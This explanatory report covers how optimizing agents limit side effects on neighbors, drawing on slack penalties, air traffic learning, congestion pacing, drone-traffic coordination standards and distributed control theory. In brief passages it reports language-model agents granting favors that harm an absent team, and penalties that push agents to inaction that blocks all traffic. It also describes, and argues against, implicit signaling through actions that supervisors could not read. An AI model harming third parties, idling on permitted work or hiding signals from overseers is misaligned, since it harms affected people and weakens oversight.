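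Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that would let an agent avoid side effects entirely. Their algorithm solves the task twice, the second time without any action that causes a side effect, and takes the difference in expected reward. For A, this slack is 64 minutes, because sending only two flights raises its own delay from 20 minutes to 84. If the agent can't complete the task without the harmful actions, the algorithm returns infinity and a person has to set the slack.

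The weakness of this method is that the agent will use all its slack even for a tiny improvement. If B were busy only one day in a hundred, rerouting all ten flights would add an expected 2.4 minutes in B, but with 64 minutes of slack, A would still hold eight of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't weigh the size of the improvement against the slack it uses.

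They tested the method in two simulations, one with a robot pushing a box across a floor that it could dirty and one with a car that could splash pedestrians. Avoiding every side effect typically required a slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. The agents had to learn the penalties from feedback. An agent with a weighted penalty performed poorly when it used a learned model of the side effects, regardless of the amount of feedback. With a perfect model, it sometimes did nearly as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. The choice between a weight and a limit may therefore matter most when the estimate of the burden is poor, as A's is.

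### Harm that only a group causes

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) gives each of several robots its own slack as they push boxes in adjoining areas of a simulated building. One robot pushing a box does no harm, but neighbors that push at the same time make a loud noise, which carries a penalty of 10. In the coordinated version, robots send their neighbors a list of the actions their slack permits, then choose a joint action. In the version without communication, each robot learns independently from an equal share of the joint penalty.

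With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects and learning without communication removed about 50%. The difference in slack use was larger. Choudhury and colleagues report that it averaged 2.6% with coordination and 9.5% without communication. The largest reduction in side effects was 90%, with seven robots, but it took far more slack, at 36% with coordination and 46% without.

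Robots that sent no messages could also divide the sacrifice very unevenly. In a test with four of them, one used 21.6% of its slack while the others each used at most 3.5%. If two neighbors are about to make noise at the same time, only one has to wait, but without a message they can't easily settle which.

These robots had information that A lacks. The study assumes that neighbors can observe each other's state, and the robots learned the penalty for their joint actions from a simulator. The silent robots' results therefore don't show how well an optimizer could do if it couldn't observe its neighbor.

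Giving weight to a joint penalty doesn't guarantee less harm either. Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran two small wheeled robots through delivery tasks. Robots that ignored side effects were in states with side effects 40% of the time. A version of the caring coefficients adapted for several agents raised this to 47%, while the researchers' own blame-based penalties lowered it to 10%. They attribute the increase to the small number of robots, which reduced the joint penalty and made each robot less cautious.

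### Learning to slow air traffic

The 2007 study by Tumer and Agogino is an early demonstration of holding back in air traffic. It used FACET, an airspace simulator developed at NASA, to simulate 300 aircraft. Two hundred of them passed through one congested point, and in the harder test the other hundred passed through a second congested point. Twenty agents at fixes around the congestion set the miles-in-trail, or required spacing, for approaching aircraft. The agents exchanged no messages and learned by trial and error. The table gives the total penalty in the harder test, with delay and congestion weighted equally.

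| How the policies were chosen | Total penalty | Traffic simulations used |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many random policies | 639 | 2,100 |
| Every agent learns from the system's score | 413 | 2,100 |
| Agents learn from exact difference rewards | 277 | 2,100 |
| Agents learn from estimated difference rewards (better of two methods) | 233 | 2,100 |
| Agents learn from exact difference rewards, with more computation | 220 | 44,100 |

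For the same amount of simulation, estimated difference rewards produced a penalty 44% lower than the shared score did.

Wider spacing at a fix reduces traffic downstream but increases delay upstream, so an agent that relieves one region burdens another. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the score. Tumer and Agogino warn that minimizing total delay may be unfair to particular regions, and their score does not measure how the delay is divided among airlines.

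In the 2008 follow-up by Tumer and Agogino, difference rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with a shared score. *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) gained up to 20% more by accounting for how agents' actions affect one another. A later stage of the project, *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management*, divided more than 35,000 agents into groups and performed 30% better than a scheduler that did not learn. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) assigned each flight to one of several agents, which can delay its departure by up to 30 minutes in five-minute steps.

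Outside aviation, *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) tested difference rewards on a small road network whose routes shared segments, so choosing one route added to the load on others. Fifty drivers learning from difference rewards reached the best possible result in both network tests. A rival method proposed by Malialis and colleagues groups roads together and imposes a larger penalty when a driver overfills one of them. It reached the best result in only one of the two tests, and it needs the capacity and current load of every road.

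The learning agents in these studies trained in simulations that counted the load everywhere, whereas A would have to act without B's current count.

### Slowing down at signs of strain

An optimizer can also hold back without any model of its neighbor, by watching for signs that a shared resource is under strain. Internet congestion control is the best-known example. A sender keeps a window, w, which is the amount of data it may have in transit at once, and adjusts it according to two rules:

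w ← w + a, if there is no sign of congestion

w ← b · w, if there is

Here a is a small fixed amount and b is a fraction, often one half. This rule is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. The sender probes for spare capacity in small steps and backs off quickly when it finds none.

The same rules could pace flights. Suppose B has room for 12 extra flights an hour, A sends 10 and a third region, C, sends 4. Neither A nor C is given B's limit, but both can detect when the total exceeds it. They halve their flows to 5 and 2, then each adds one flight an hour until they reach 8 and 5, which again exceeds the limit. The next cut leaves them at 4 and 2.5. Adding the same amount to both flows doesn't change the gap between them, while halving both flows halves it, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and the two regions move toward equal shares without exchanging messages.

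The drawback is that some capacity goes unused. Once the pattern settles, A and C together send an average of about 9 flights an hour through a space that could take 12, and they still go slightly over the limit one hour in four.

Gentler rules can reduce the waste. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) includes a rule that a language model devised for internet traffic. The rule halves the window after heavy data loss, and cuts it by a quarter after mild loss or by a tenth when delays rise without loss. The window grows only when there is no loss, delays are steady and throughput is not falling. After each change, the sender waits two seconds to observe the effect.

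*HiveMind* (2026) paces AI agents that share access to a language model. Its controller compares the average response time with a target. By default, it raises the number of simultaneous requests in steps of 0.5 and lowers it by half. It also reads the remaining quota that some providers report with each reply and can pause agents before the quota runs out.

Pacing works only if the strain affects the system causing it. An internet sender loses its own data when the network is full. But if B makes room for A's flights by delaying its own, A's flights may arrive on time, and A would respond by sending more. The method suits cases where the sender can observe the strain directly. For example, *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) trains aircraft with a penalty that grows as the gap to the aircraft ahead or behind falls below a desired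 distance. An aircraft can observe that gap far more easily than one control center can observe another's workload.

Pacing also responds only after a system is already strained. When a network is slightly overfull, it drops some data and the sender can transmit it again, but when an airspace sector is overfull, the aircraft are already in it.

### Guessing the neighbor's load

Without a signal from B, A has to assume how busy B is. If A holds eight flights because it assumes B is busy, it wastes 64 minutes on every quiet day. If it sends all ten because it assumes B is quiet, it adds 176 minutes to the total on every busy day. Changing the weight or the slack only changes which of these mistakes A makes.

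How well an agent can learn when its actions cause harm depends on what it can observe. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated their tests after removing the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's data, and the puddles and pedestrians from the car's. The same action in what looked like the same situation could then bring a penalty one time and none the next, and the agents became worse at avoiding side effects. A has the same problem because it can't observe B's traffic.

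The quotas in *HiveMind* suggest a better remedy, which is for the owner of the shared resource to publish how much is left. A could then hold back only on days when B needs it to. But A would need information from B as well as its own data.

### Penalties that favor inaction

A large enough penalty makes doing nothing the best choice. When Tumer and Agogino gave congestion all the weight and delay none, every method they tried arrived at the same solution, with spacing so wide that it blocked all traffic. Congestion fell to zero, and the resulting delay did not count against the agents.

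A milder version appears in current AI agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that ask each other for favors, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalizing such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favors the researchers had set up as traps. Part of this reduction came from helping less, since the agents granted 70.5% of favors overall, down from 77.5%, and the success rate of those asking fell by the same amount.

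*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that even the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines can encourage agents to do nothing in nonlinear environments, where a small change can have a large effect. If moving one flight can rearrange a whole day's traffic, almost any action by A looks drastic compared with doing nothing.

One way to keep an agent from holding back too much is to limit how much performance it can give up to avoid harm. An agent allowed to lose at most 30 minutes, for example, can't abandon its task. Another way is to make the penalty for harm no larger than necessary. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives a formula for the penalty that would keep harm below a target, which someone still has to choose. The penalty grows as the target gets stricter.

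*The Helpful Agent Problem* also tried feedback in place of a penalty. When an agent's changes broke something downstream, an automatic check either listed the files edited in the last round or identified the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favors, but in safer ways. Similar feedback from B might lead A to send the same flights an hour later instead of keeping them on the ground.

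### Undoing and obstructing

Some baselines reward an agent for stopping harmless change or for undoing its own work. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to undo work, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that undoing it is sometimes desirable.

For example, an agent that takes the factory key ought to put it back. A stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once, for taking the key. After that, doing nothing would also leave the agent holding the key, so keeping it adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to return it. The caring coefficients avoid this problem because they reward the agent for what the other agent can still achieve, whatever the world looked like before.

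The 2021 paper's more basic objection is that doing nothing may not be safe. If A normally spaces out the aircraft entering B, they could all arrive at once during an hour in which A does nothing. Compared with that hour, nearly everything A does looks harmless. Designers can instead use a known safe policy as the baseline, such as the spacing that A's controllers would apply by hand, but someone then has to establish that this policy is safe for B.

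### Many small burdens

Sending two flights through B is safe when one region does it but not when several do it at once. If six regions each send two on a busy day, the 12 flights put B ten over its limit and add 300 minutes of delay.

Researchers have answered this by making the penalty depend on the total. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (2026) deals with a similar problem, since one prescription adds very little to a ward's drug resistance but many together can add a lot. Its penalty is

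R_resist = 0.4 · (ρ_i + 20 · ρ_p²)

where ρ_i is the resistant fraction of one patient's bacteria and ρ_p is the average for the ward. Because the ward's average is squared, a rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.24 to the ward's part of the penalty, while a rise from 40% to 50% adds 0.72. The same step costs three times as much on a ward that already has a serious problem.

Other penalties curve the opposite way. Rustagi and Saisubramanian used a logarithmic one in their simulations, reasoning that an eleventh robot hardly matters in a corridor that ten are already blocking. This may be accurate for corridors, but it means the penalty rises little when an optimizer adds to an existing burden. Malialis and colleagues and Rădulescu and colleagues both used a test in which 100 tourists choose among six stretches of beach with room for six people each. The highest total score comes from putting six people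 on each of five stretches and the other 70 on the sixth. An optimizer that used such a score for air traffic would learn to protect most of its neighbors by sending all the excess traffic to one of them.

For B, where each excess flight adds the same 30 minutes, a difference reward would penalize each of the six regions by 60 minutes, because without that region's two flights B would have been eight over its limit instead of ten. A region would lose only 16 minutes by holding its two flights, so the penalty gives it a reason to hold them. But the penalty depends on how many flights the other five regions are sending, which no region can work out from its own traffic.

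## Announcing plans: content, recipients and timing

Region B doesn't have region A's plans unless A sends a notice. In the two-region example, sending one cut the expected total delay from 140 minutes to 68, assuming that B could use the notice. "Expect rerouted traffic because of the storm" would be accurate, but it would not specify how many aircraft B should prepare for, or when.

### What a usable notice contains

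| Part of the notice | What A might send | How B can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Reroute ten flights around the storm | Recognize the flights when they appear |
| Expected effect at the shared boundary | Ten more aircraft crossing into B from the west | Add them to the traffic in the right sectors |
| Time window | 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. | Compare them with its own flights in that hour |
| Uncertainty | 70% likely, and none if the storm clears | Decide whether preparing is worthwhile |
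| Expiry time | Ignore after 2:30 p.m. unless A renews it | Stop preparing if A goes quiet |
| Way to reply | The address of A's system, with answers due by 2 p.m. | Object, or suggest another hour |

A plans in terms of its own flights and delays, while B needs information about what will enter its airspace. A therefore has to translate its plan into an effect at the boundary, such as ten aircraft arriving from the west. B can add those aircraft to its own traffic without being told how A reached its decision.

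The time window can change the size of the burden. On a busy day, ten more flights in a single hour put B eight over its limit. If five arrive in each of two equally busy hours, B is three over in each, or six in all.

B also needs to know how likely the flights are. If they come, a warning saves B 18 minutes on each of the eight excess flights, or 144 minutes. Suppose that preparing for flights that never arrive costs B 36 minutes, because it has spaced out its own traffic for nothing. With q for the probability that they come, B should prepare when

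144q > 36(1 − q)

which means when q is above 20%. A notice that ten flights "may" arrive is no help here, since it fits a probability of 10% as well as one of 90%.

An expiry time keeps B from acting on an outdated announcement. If the storm weakens and the probability falls to 10%, B loses an expected 18 minutes by continuing to prepare. A could send a cancellation, but the message could get lost, or A could crash before sending it. With an expiry time, B stops preparing when the announcement expires unless A renews it.

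The reply address matters even when A doesn't intend to wait for an answer. Without it, B may have nobody to contact when something goes wrong, as happened to the company that couldn't trace the price-monitoring agent.

Neighboring systems can put all this into a fixed form or into ordinary language. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes the trade-off. A small vocabulary can give each word an exact meaning, but the receiver may misread it unless both sides use the same version of the same language. A large vocabulary leaves room to explain, but the two sides may have to talk for some time before they agree on what their words mean. A fixed form is probably better for a count of aircraft and an hour of arrival, while free text suits unusual cases the form's designers did not foresee.

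### Forecasts and commitments

A can announce its plan as a forecast ("A will probably reroute ten flights") or as a commitment ("A will send no more than ten flights"). B has to consider how likely a forecast is to be right, but if it trusts a commitment, it can offer its remaining capacity to another region. A commitment also restricts what A may do. If A has promised to send at most four flights and the storm then closes its other routes, it must hold six on the ground, adding 8 minutes to each.

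Promise theory, the subject of Burgess's paper, helps clarify what a sender can commit to. The theory dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a program whose agents manage data center computers without central control. Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A can promise to release no more than ten flights, but it can't promise that B will stay within its limit, because that depends on B's traffic and decisions. A notice can therefore commit the sender to its planned action but can only forecast the effect on the neighbor.

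A promise needs two sides before it has any influence. Burgess writes an offer with a plus sign and an acceptance with a minus sign:

A —(+b_A)→ B

B —(−b_B)→ A

Here b_A is what A offers and b_B is what B will accept. Only the overlap, b_A ∩ b_B, passes from A to B. If A offers the route and arrival time of every flight but B's software accepts only hourly totals, B can use only the totals.

Promises can also have conditions. A might promise b, to send only two flights, on condition c, that B reports it is busy:

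A —(+b | c)→ B

This promise isn't complete until B offers the report and A promises B to accept it. Those promises turn the notice into a two-way exchange.

Burgess contrasts voluntary cooperation with an imposition, in which the sender tries to make the receiver accept something without arranging it first. He compares this to throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. Much of what an optimizer sends its neighbors is like an imposition, because the extra aircraft arrive whether or not B has accepted the notice.

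That difference limits how far another part of the theory applies. Burgess holds that the receiver decides what happens to a message, and that if a broken promise disrupts the receiver, only the receiver's own policy is at fault, since it could have arranged alternatives. This is reasonable for a customer who can choose between suppliers. But B did not choose to be next to A and has no other source of advance information about A's flights, so it makes little sense to hold B responsible for relying on a commitment that A breaks.

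A sender that can no longer keep a commitment should warn others before the failure affects them. Designers of automation that works alongside people have long had this concern. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing so smoothly that the crew notices nothing wrong until the autopilot is close to its limit, and the crew then has to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft with no time to prepare. A fixed alarm threshold only partly solves this, because it can trigger too early in one situation and too late in another. Region A would similarly warn B when A's holding areas are nearly full, since A might then have to release more flights than it promised.

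### Finding neighbors the sender does not know

A knows that it borders B, but many optimizers don't have a list of their neighbors. A delivery company planning a drone flight across a city can't know which other companies will have drones in the air that afternoon, and the mix will be different an hour later.

One solution is to broadcast the plan to everybody. This reaches unknown neighbors, but it gives competitors the details of every delivery, and most recipients will have no use for the message. Another is to keep all plans in one central database, whose operator then holds everyone's data. Drone traffic management uses a directory instead. ASTM (2022), a standards organization, describes the method in F3548-21, its specification for how different operators' systems work together.

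The directory is called the discovery and synchronization service. According to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the documentation of an open-source version, it connects systems that operate in the same area without storing or processing the details of their flights. Planning a flight takes six steps:

1. The operator's system describes the flight as one or more volumes of airspace, each with a start time and an end time. The standard's name for such a plan is an operational intent.
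2. The system asks the discovery service which other plans involve the same airspace at the same time. The reply identifies those plans and the systems that manage them.
3. The system contacts the other systems directly and gets the details, together with a version number for each plan. The number changes whenever the owner changes the plan.
4. The system compares the volumes and, if they overlap, looks for another route or time.
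5. The system files its own plan with the discovery service and includes the version numbers of all the relevant plans.
6. The discovery service accepts the plan and names the systems that have subscribed to news about that area. The operator's system then sends them the details.

The version numbers make it hard to ignore a neighbor by accident. In conformance tests by InterUSS, a filing fails if it overlaps another plan and lacks that plan's version number, and the reply lists the conflicting plans. InterUSS also tests the last step, including the reply that names earlier subscribers. Filing a plan can also create a subscription, which notifies the operator of later flights.

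Suppose two companies plan flights through the same block of airspace at the same moment, and each finds it empty. The first to file succeeds. The second company's filing fails because it lacks the version number of the first company's plan, so the second company has to check the airspace again. Regions A and C had no such protection when they both requested room from B on the same afternoon.

A version number proves only that a system has obtained the latest plan, not that it has used the plan well. The standard leaves decisions about overlaps to the operators' systems and the rules they follow. The directory also finds only neighbors in the airspace that the sender searches, so if a drone's detour creates noise or delay somewhere else, the people affected won't appear in the reply. An optimizer still has to predict where its side effects will occur before it can use a directory to find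 whom to notify.

Plans in this system are closer to commitments than to forecasts. Each plan's status begins as "accepted" and becomes "activated" when the flight is under way. It changes to "nonconforming" if the drone leaves its announced volume, and to "contingent" if the drone can't get back to its plan. Other operators therefore learn what a company intends to do and when a flight has departed from that plan.

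### The rules for drones in 2026

A technical standard is voluntary until a regulator or a contract requires it. In the United States, the FAA published a proposed rule, Part 108, on August 7, 2025, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Operators would use automated data service providers to keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that an operator could hire a provider or act as its own, and that the services would be vetted and tested and would have to conform to industry standards. A companion rule, Part 146, would require providers to be certified, according to *Flying* magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

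The FAA had still not issued the final rule in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that Congress set a December 7 deadline and that the text had been under White House review since July 10. In the meantime, the agency approves services through an interim process. Its application form, the *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, requires a report from an accepted test system for any service that detects conflicts between planned flights. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes a field test of the technology, in which the FAA, NASA and companies used a discovery service to coordinate flight plans.

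Under one part of the proposal, drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but in some circumstances a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to yield to the drone. This gives pilots a strong reason to broadcast, but it shifts the burden of yielding onto those without the equipment, who may have no way of knowing that a drone is near. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation on *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* and asked for more comments on this point. Ryan adds that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

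ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* outlines a planned new edition of the standard. It would add rules on priority, negotiation and fairness, and would allow overlapping plans where regulations permit them. The outline also states that EU guidance on U-space, the EU's system of drone traffic services, names F3548-21 as a possible means of compliance.

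These additions address a weakness of first-come filing, under which an urgent medical flight has to plan around a parcel delivery announced earlier. A group of US operators already has an arrangement for this. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the delivery company DroneUp, describes two priority levels that operators must support by March 6, 2026. High-priority plans may conflict with low-priority ones, and operators must justify to a committee their use of the higher level.

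ASTM also limits the existing edition's safety case to resolving conflicts between plans before they become conflicts between aircraft, so drones still need sensors and other means of avoiding collisions in flight.

### When messages are fast enough

A notice has to arrive before the effect it describes. If a rerouted flight takes an hour to reach B, a notice that takes 3 minutes leaves B 57 minutes to adjust. Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall (2010) proved a precise, general result in control theory about how the speed of messages compares with the speed of effects, in *Convexity of optimal control over networks with delays and arbitrary topology*. It builds on their earlier paper, *A Simple Condition for the Convexity of Optimal Control over Networks* (2005).

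Suppose every subsystem in a network has its own controller, and a designer wants the set of controllers that makes the whole network perform best. The controllers are linear, so doubling everything a controller has measured would double its response. In general, no efficient way to find the best set is known. But if messages between controllers travel at least as fast as the effects of their actions, the problem becomes convex. A convex problem is shaped like a bowl, so any solution that can't be improved by a small change is the best one overall, and standard methods can find it.

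To state this exactly, let p_ij be the time before an action by controller j affects the measurements at subsystem i. Let t_ij be the time before controller i can use a measurement from subsystem j. The condition is

p_ij ≥ t_ij, for every pair i and j

together with the triangle inequality, t_ki + t_ij ≥ t_kj. The triangle inequality means that relaying a message through a third controller is never quicker than the stated time. Designers can always satisfy it by sending each message along the fastest available route.

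The reason this helps has to do with feedback. Let K stand for all the controllers together and G for the effect of their actions on the measurements. The designer wants to minimize

‖P_11 + P_12 K(I − GK)⁻¹ P_21‖

where P_11 is the effect of outside disturbances on performance without any control, P_12 is the effect of control actions on performance, and P_21 is the effect of disturbances on the measurements. The double bars measure the size of the result. K must also belong to S, the set of controllers that respect the message delays.

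The difficulty is that K appears inside an inverse, so the cost is not bowl-shaped in K. For a network that is stable on its own, the designer can substitute Q = K(I − GK)⁻¹. The expression becomes P_11 + P_12 Q P_21, which makes the cost convex in Q. But the designer now has to ensure that Q corresponds to controllers that respect the delays. Expanding the inverse gives

Q = K + KGK + KGKGK + …

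The term KGK describes an indirect route in which one controller acts on a measurement, the action affects another subsystem, and a second controller responds to what it measures there. If KGK is in S whenever K is, a property called quadratic invariance, then every term in the sum respects the delays, and so does Q. The designer can then search over Q under the original delay limits and convert the answer back into K.

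For networks with delays, Rotkowitz and colleagues show that quadratic invariance holds exactly when

t_ki + p_ij + t_jl ≥ t_kl, for all i, j, k and l

The left side is the time that news from subsystem l takes to reach controller k indirectly, through controller j's action and its effect on subsystem i. The right side is the time a direct message takes. If the direct message is never slower, controller k can't learn anything sooner by watching for the effects of its neighbors' actions. The simpler condition p_ij ≥ t_ij guarantees this, because replacing p_ij with t_ij can't increase the left side, and applying the triangle inequality twice shows that the result is still at least as large as the right side.

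Rotkowitz and colleagues were surprised to find that computation time makes the condition easier to meet. If controller j needs time c_j to process its data, and t_ij now counts only the transmission of raw measurements, the requirement becomes p_ij + c_j ≥ t_ij. Information that travels indirectly must wait for controller j to finish computing and act, while the raw measurement can go directly to the other controllers.

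The paper applies the result to vehicles in formation. Disturbances between aircraft travel at about the speed of sound, so two aircraft a kilometer apart have roughly three seconds before one's movement affects the other, and a radio message takes far less. The required message speed also depends on the route. If effects spread in every direction on a square grid but messages travel only along the edges, an effect crosses a diagonal in √2 times the time it takes to cross one edge, while a message has to cover two edges. Messages must therefore travel along each edge about 41% faster than effects do.

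Electrical disturbances leave much less time to warn neighbors than aircraft do. A power company can still improve its chances of warning them in time by laying fiber-optic cable alongside its transmission lines, so that every physical connection also has a direct message path.

The theorem offers some support for signaling, but its scope is narrow. It concerns how hard it is to find the best linear controllers and does not guarantee that they will perform well. The two-region example isn't linear, since extra flights do B no harm until its spare room runs out. The theorem also requires messages to carry measurements, such as B's current load, and to travel in every direction that effects do, so a notice from A alone would not meet its conditions. Finally, the theorem assumes that a single designer chooses all the controllers to serve one shared objective. Separately built systems with their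 own objectives can make a network unstable even when their messages are fast and honest.

### Signaling through actions

Rotkowitz and colleagues treat a missing channel as an extremely long message delay, so the condition fails if A's actions affect B but A can't send B messages. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968, using an example with only two controllers, that the best behavior can be strange when the condition fails.

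A system starts at a random position x_0, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The first controller observes x_0 exactly and moves the system by u_1, to x_1 = x_0 + u_1. The second controller sees only a noisy reading, x_1 + v, where v has a standard deviation of 1. It then subtracts its own correction, u_2, and tries to bring the system to zero. The cost to both is

k²u_1² + (x_1 − u_2)²

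The first controller has good information about the system but is penalized for moving, while the second can move without penalty but lacks the system's exact position. This table gives the average cost for k = 0.2 and σ = 5.

| What the controllers do | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best pair of linear controllers | 0.96 |
| First controller moves the system to +5 or −5, whichever has the same sign as x_0 | 0.40 |
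| First controller moves the system to the nearest multiple of 6 | 0.22 |
| First controller sends x_0 in an exact message and doesn't move | 0 |

With rounding, the first controller moves a system that starts at 7.1 to 6. If the second controller reads 6.8, it rounds to the nearest multiple of 6, subtracts 6 and brings the system to zero. It makes a mistake only when the noise is larger than 3, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The first controller moves the system mainly so that the second can work out where it is, since the move does little to bring the system closer to zero.

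Rounding makes these controllers nonlinear. Before this example, control theorists had good reason to expect linear controllers to be best in problems with this kind of cost and noise. Without a communication channel, rounding gives an average cost of 0.22, whereas an exact message would reduce the cost to zero.

In air traffic, A could signal in a similar way by sending flights in groups of four when it predicted that more would follow and in groups of three when it didn't. Such a code would distort A's traffic, and B could benefit only if it could decode it. People supervising the two systems might see only odd groupings of aircraft. An ordinary notice would avoid all three problems.

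### Messages between cars and traffic lights

Adaptive cruise control uses radar or another sensor to keep a car at a set distance behind the one ahead. In cooperative versions, the car ahead also sends a radio message when it brakes. The sensor can detect a slowdown only after the car ahead has begun to lose speed, so the message lets the follower respond sooner.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much this matters in a line of cars. Suppose they all travel at v = 30 meters per second and the leader brakes at 3 meters per second squared, which stops it in 150 meters. Each follower starts to brake d seconds after the car in front of it and may end up g = 5 meters closer to that car than before. If s_n is the braking distance of one car, the car behind it has

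s_{n+1} = s_n + g − v·d

With sensors alone and a delay of 0.5 seconds, every car has 10 meters less to stop in than the one ahead, so a mild slowdown at the front leads to an emergency stop further back. The first follower has to brake at 3.2 meters per second squared, the fifth at 4.5 and the tenth at 9, which is close to the most a car can manage on a dry road.

If radio messages cut the delay to 0.1 seconds, each follower loses only 3 meters while it reacts, which is within the 5 meters it can spare, so all the cars can brake as gently as the leader. The same is true for any delay below g/v, or one sixth of a second.

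The messages account for all of this improvement because nothing else in the calculation changed. A test on a real road would also need to keep the cars, gaps and control software the same, with the radio on in some runs and off in others. Keeping the gap constant matters most, since designers may use the faster warning to let cars follow more closely. For cars 5 meters long, shortening the gap from 45 meters to 30 would raise the capacity of a lane from 2,160 cars an hour to about 3,090. The shorter gap would directly cause the extra capacity, and the messages would contribute by making that gap safe.

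In Surtrac, a system for controlling traffic lights, each junction plans its own lights from the traffic it detects, then sends the next junction a forecast of the cars its plan will release, so that the next junction can plan further ahead. Suppose cars take 40 seconds to drive between two junctions, the second junction detects them only for the last 10 seconds, and it needs 25 seconds to serve the side street. Without a message, the second junction may turn the side street green just before a group of 12 cars comes into range, and those cars then wait about 15 seconds each. With 40 seconds' notice, it can serve the side street first and turn the main road green again before the cars arrive.

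These are forecasts, since the first junction may change its plan when new traffic appears. Their value is also hard to isolate. When Surtrac replaces fixed-timetable lights, the junctions start responding to live traffic and exchanging forecasts at the same time, so shorter waits afterward could come from either change. Separating the two would take a third set of runs, in which the junctions plan from live traffic without exchanging forecasts.

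## Why sharing plans does not align goals

The timing theorem assumes a shared objective. Without one, prompt and accurate messages can leave everyone worse off than silence would. Control engineers have studied this problem mostly in systems that use model predictive control. Such a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. Region A might plan six hours of traffic, apply the first hour of the plan and then replan with the latest weather.

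Such a controller always has a forecast of its own actions, so sending the forecast to a neighbor takes little extra work. Pannocchia (2019), in *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, compares designs for linked controllers using a model in which the next state of subsystem i is

x_i⁺ = A_i x_i + B_i u_i + Σ_j B_ij u_j

x_i is the subsystem's current state, u_i is its controller's action, and u_j is the action of neighbor j. The matrices A_i, B_i and B_ij set the strength of each effect, so B_ij is the coupling. Controller i's cost function, V_i, adds up its squared distance from its target and its squared effort over the planning period.

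In the first design, the controllers exchange nothing, and each minimizes its own cost V_i as if the coupling were zero. In the second, they exchange plans but keep their own objectives. Each controller minimizes V_i given its neighbors' latest plans, then announces its new plan, and may repeat this several times before acting. In the third, they send the same kind of messages, but every controller minimizes the cost of the whole system, V = Σ ρ_i V_i, where ρ_i is the weight on subsystem i.

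### Two controllers that send true messages

A small example with a single decision shows how the designs differ. Controller i chooses u_i to minimize

(u_i + a·u_j − 1)² + 0.5·u_i²

The first term measures how far the combined effect of both actions is from a target of 1, and the second measures effort. The coupling, a, is the strength of the neighbor's action relative to the controller's own. The best reply to an announced plan u_j is

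u_i = (1 − a·u_j)/1.5

Suppose a = 2 and both controllers start with plans of zero. Each responds by planning 0.667, but the combined effect would then be 2, far over the target. When each learns of the other's new plan, both cut back to −0.222, which is far too low. Their next plans are 0.963 and then −0.617, and the swings keep growing. Every message truthfully states what the sender plans to do at that moment. If the controllers act on their fourth plans, each has a cost of 8.32. Without messages, both would have chosen 0.667, at a cost of 1.22 each.

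The plans would stay the same only at the Nash equilibrium of 0.286, where each plan is the best reply to the other and each controller has a loss of 0.061. But any distance from this equilibrium grows by a third in each round, so the exchange moves the plans away from it.

If both controllers minimize the sum of the two costs, the best reply becomes (6 − 8u_j)/11. Starting from zero, the plans move to 0.545, 0.149 and 0.437 before settling at 0.316. Each controller's cost is then 0.053, which is lower than at the selfish equilibrium.

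| Design | Plan when a = 0.5 | Cost to each | Plan when a = 2 | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 1.222 |
| Exchange of plans, own objectives | 0.5 | 0.188 | Never settles | Keeps rising |
| Exchange of plans, joint objective | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.316 | 0.053 |

With weaker coupling, messages help even if the objectives stay separate. In this example, the selfish exchange settles whenever a is below 1.5, and at a = 0.5 its result is only 3% worse than the joint optimum.

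Slower reactions don't solve the problem when a = 2. Suppose each controller moves only halfway toward its best reply each round. If both start from exactly the same plan, they now reach the selfish equilibrium. But if one starts at 0 and the other at 0.1, the gap between them grows by a sixth every round. Under the joint objective, the same half steps shrink the gap.

### Tests on simulated power grids and chemical plants

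Venkat, Rawlings and Wright (2005), in *Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control*, found the same problem in a simulated plant with two linked subsystems. The controllers' plans had not settled after 100 rounds of exchange, and the plant became unstable when the controllers acted on them. When the controllers used a joint objective, one round of exchange was enough to stabilize the plant.

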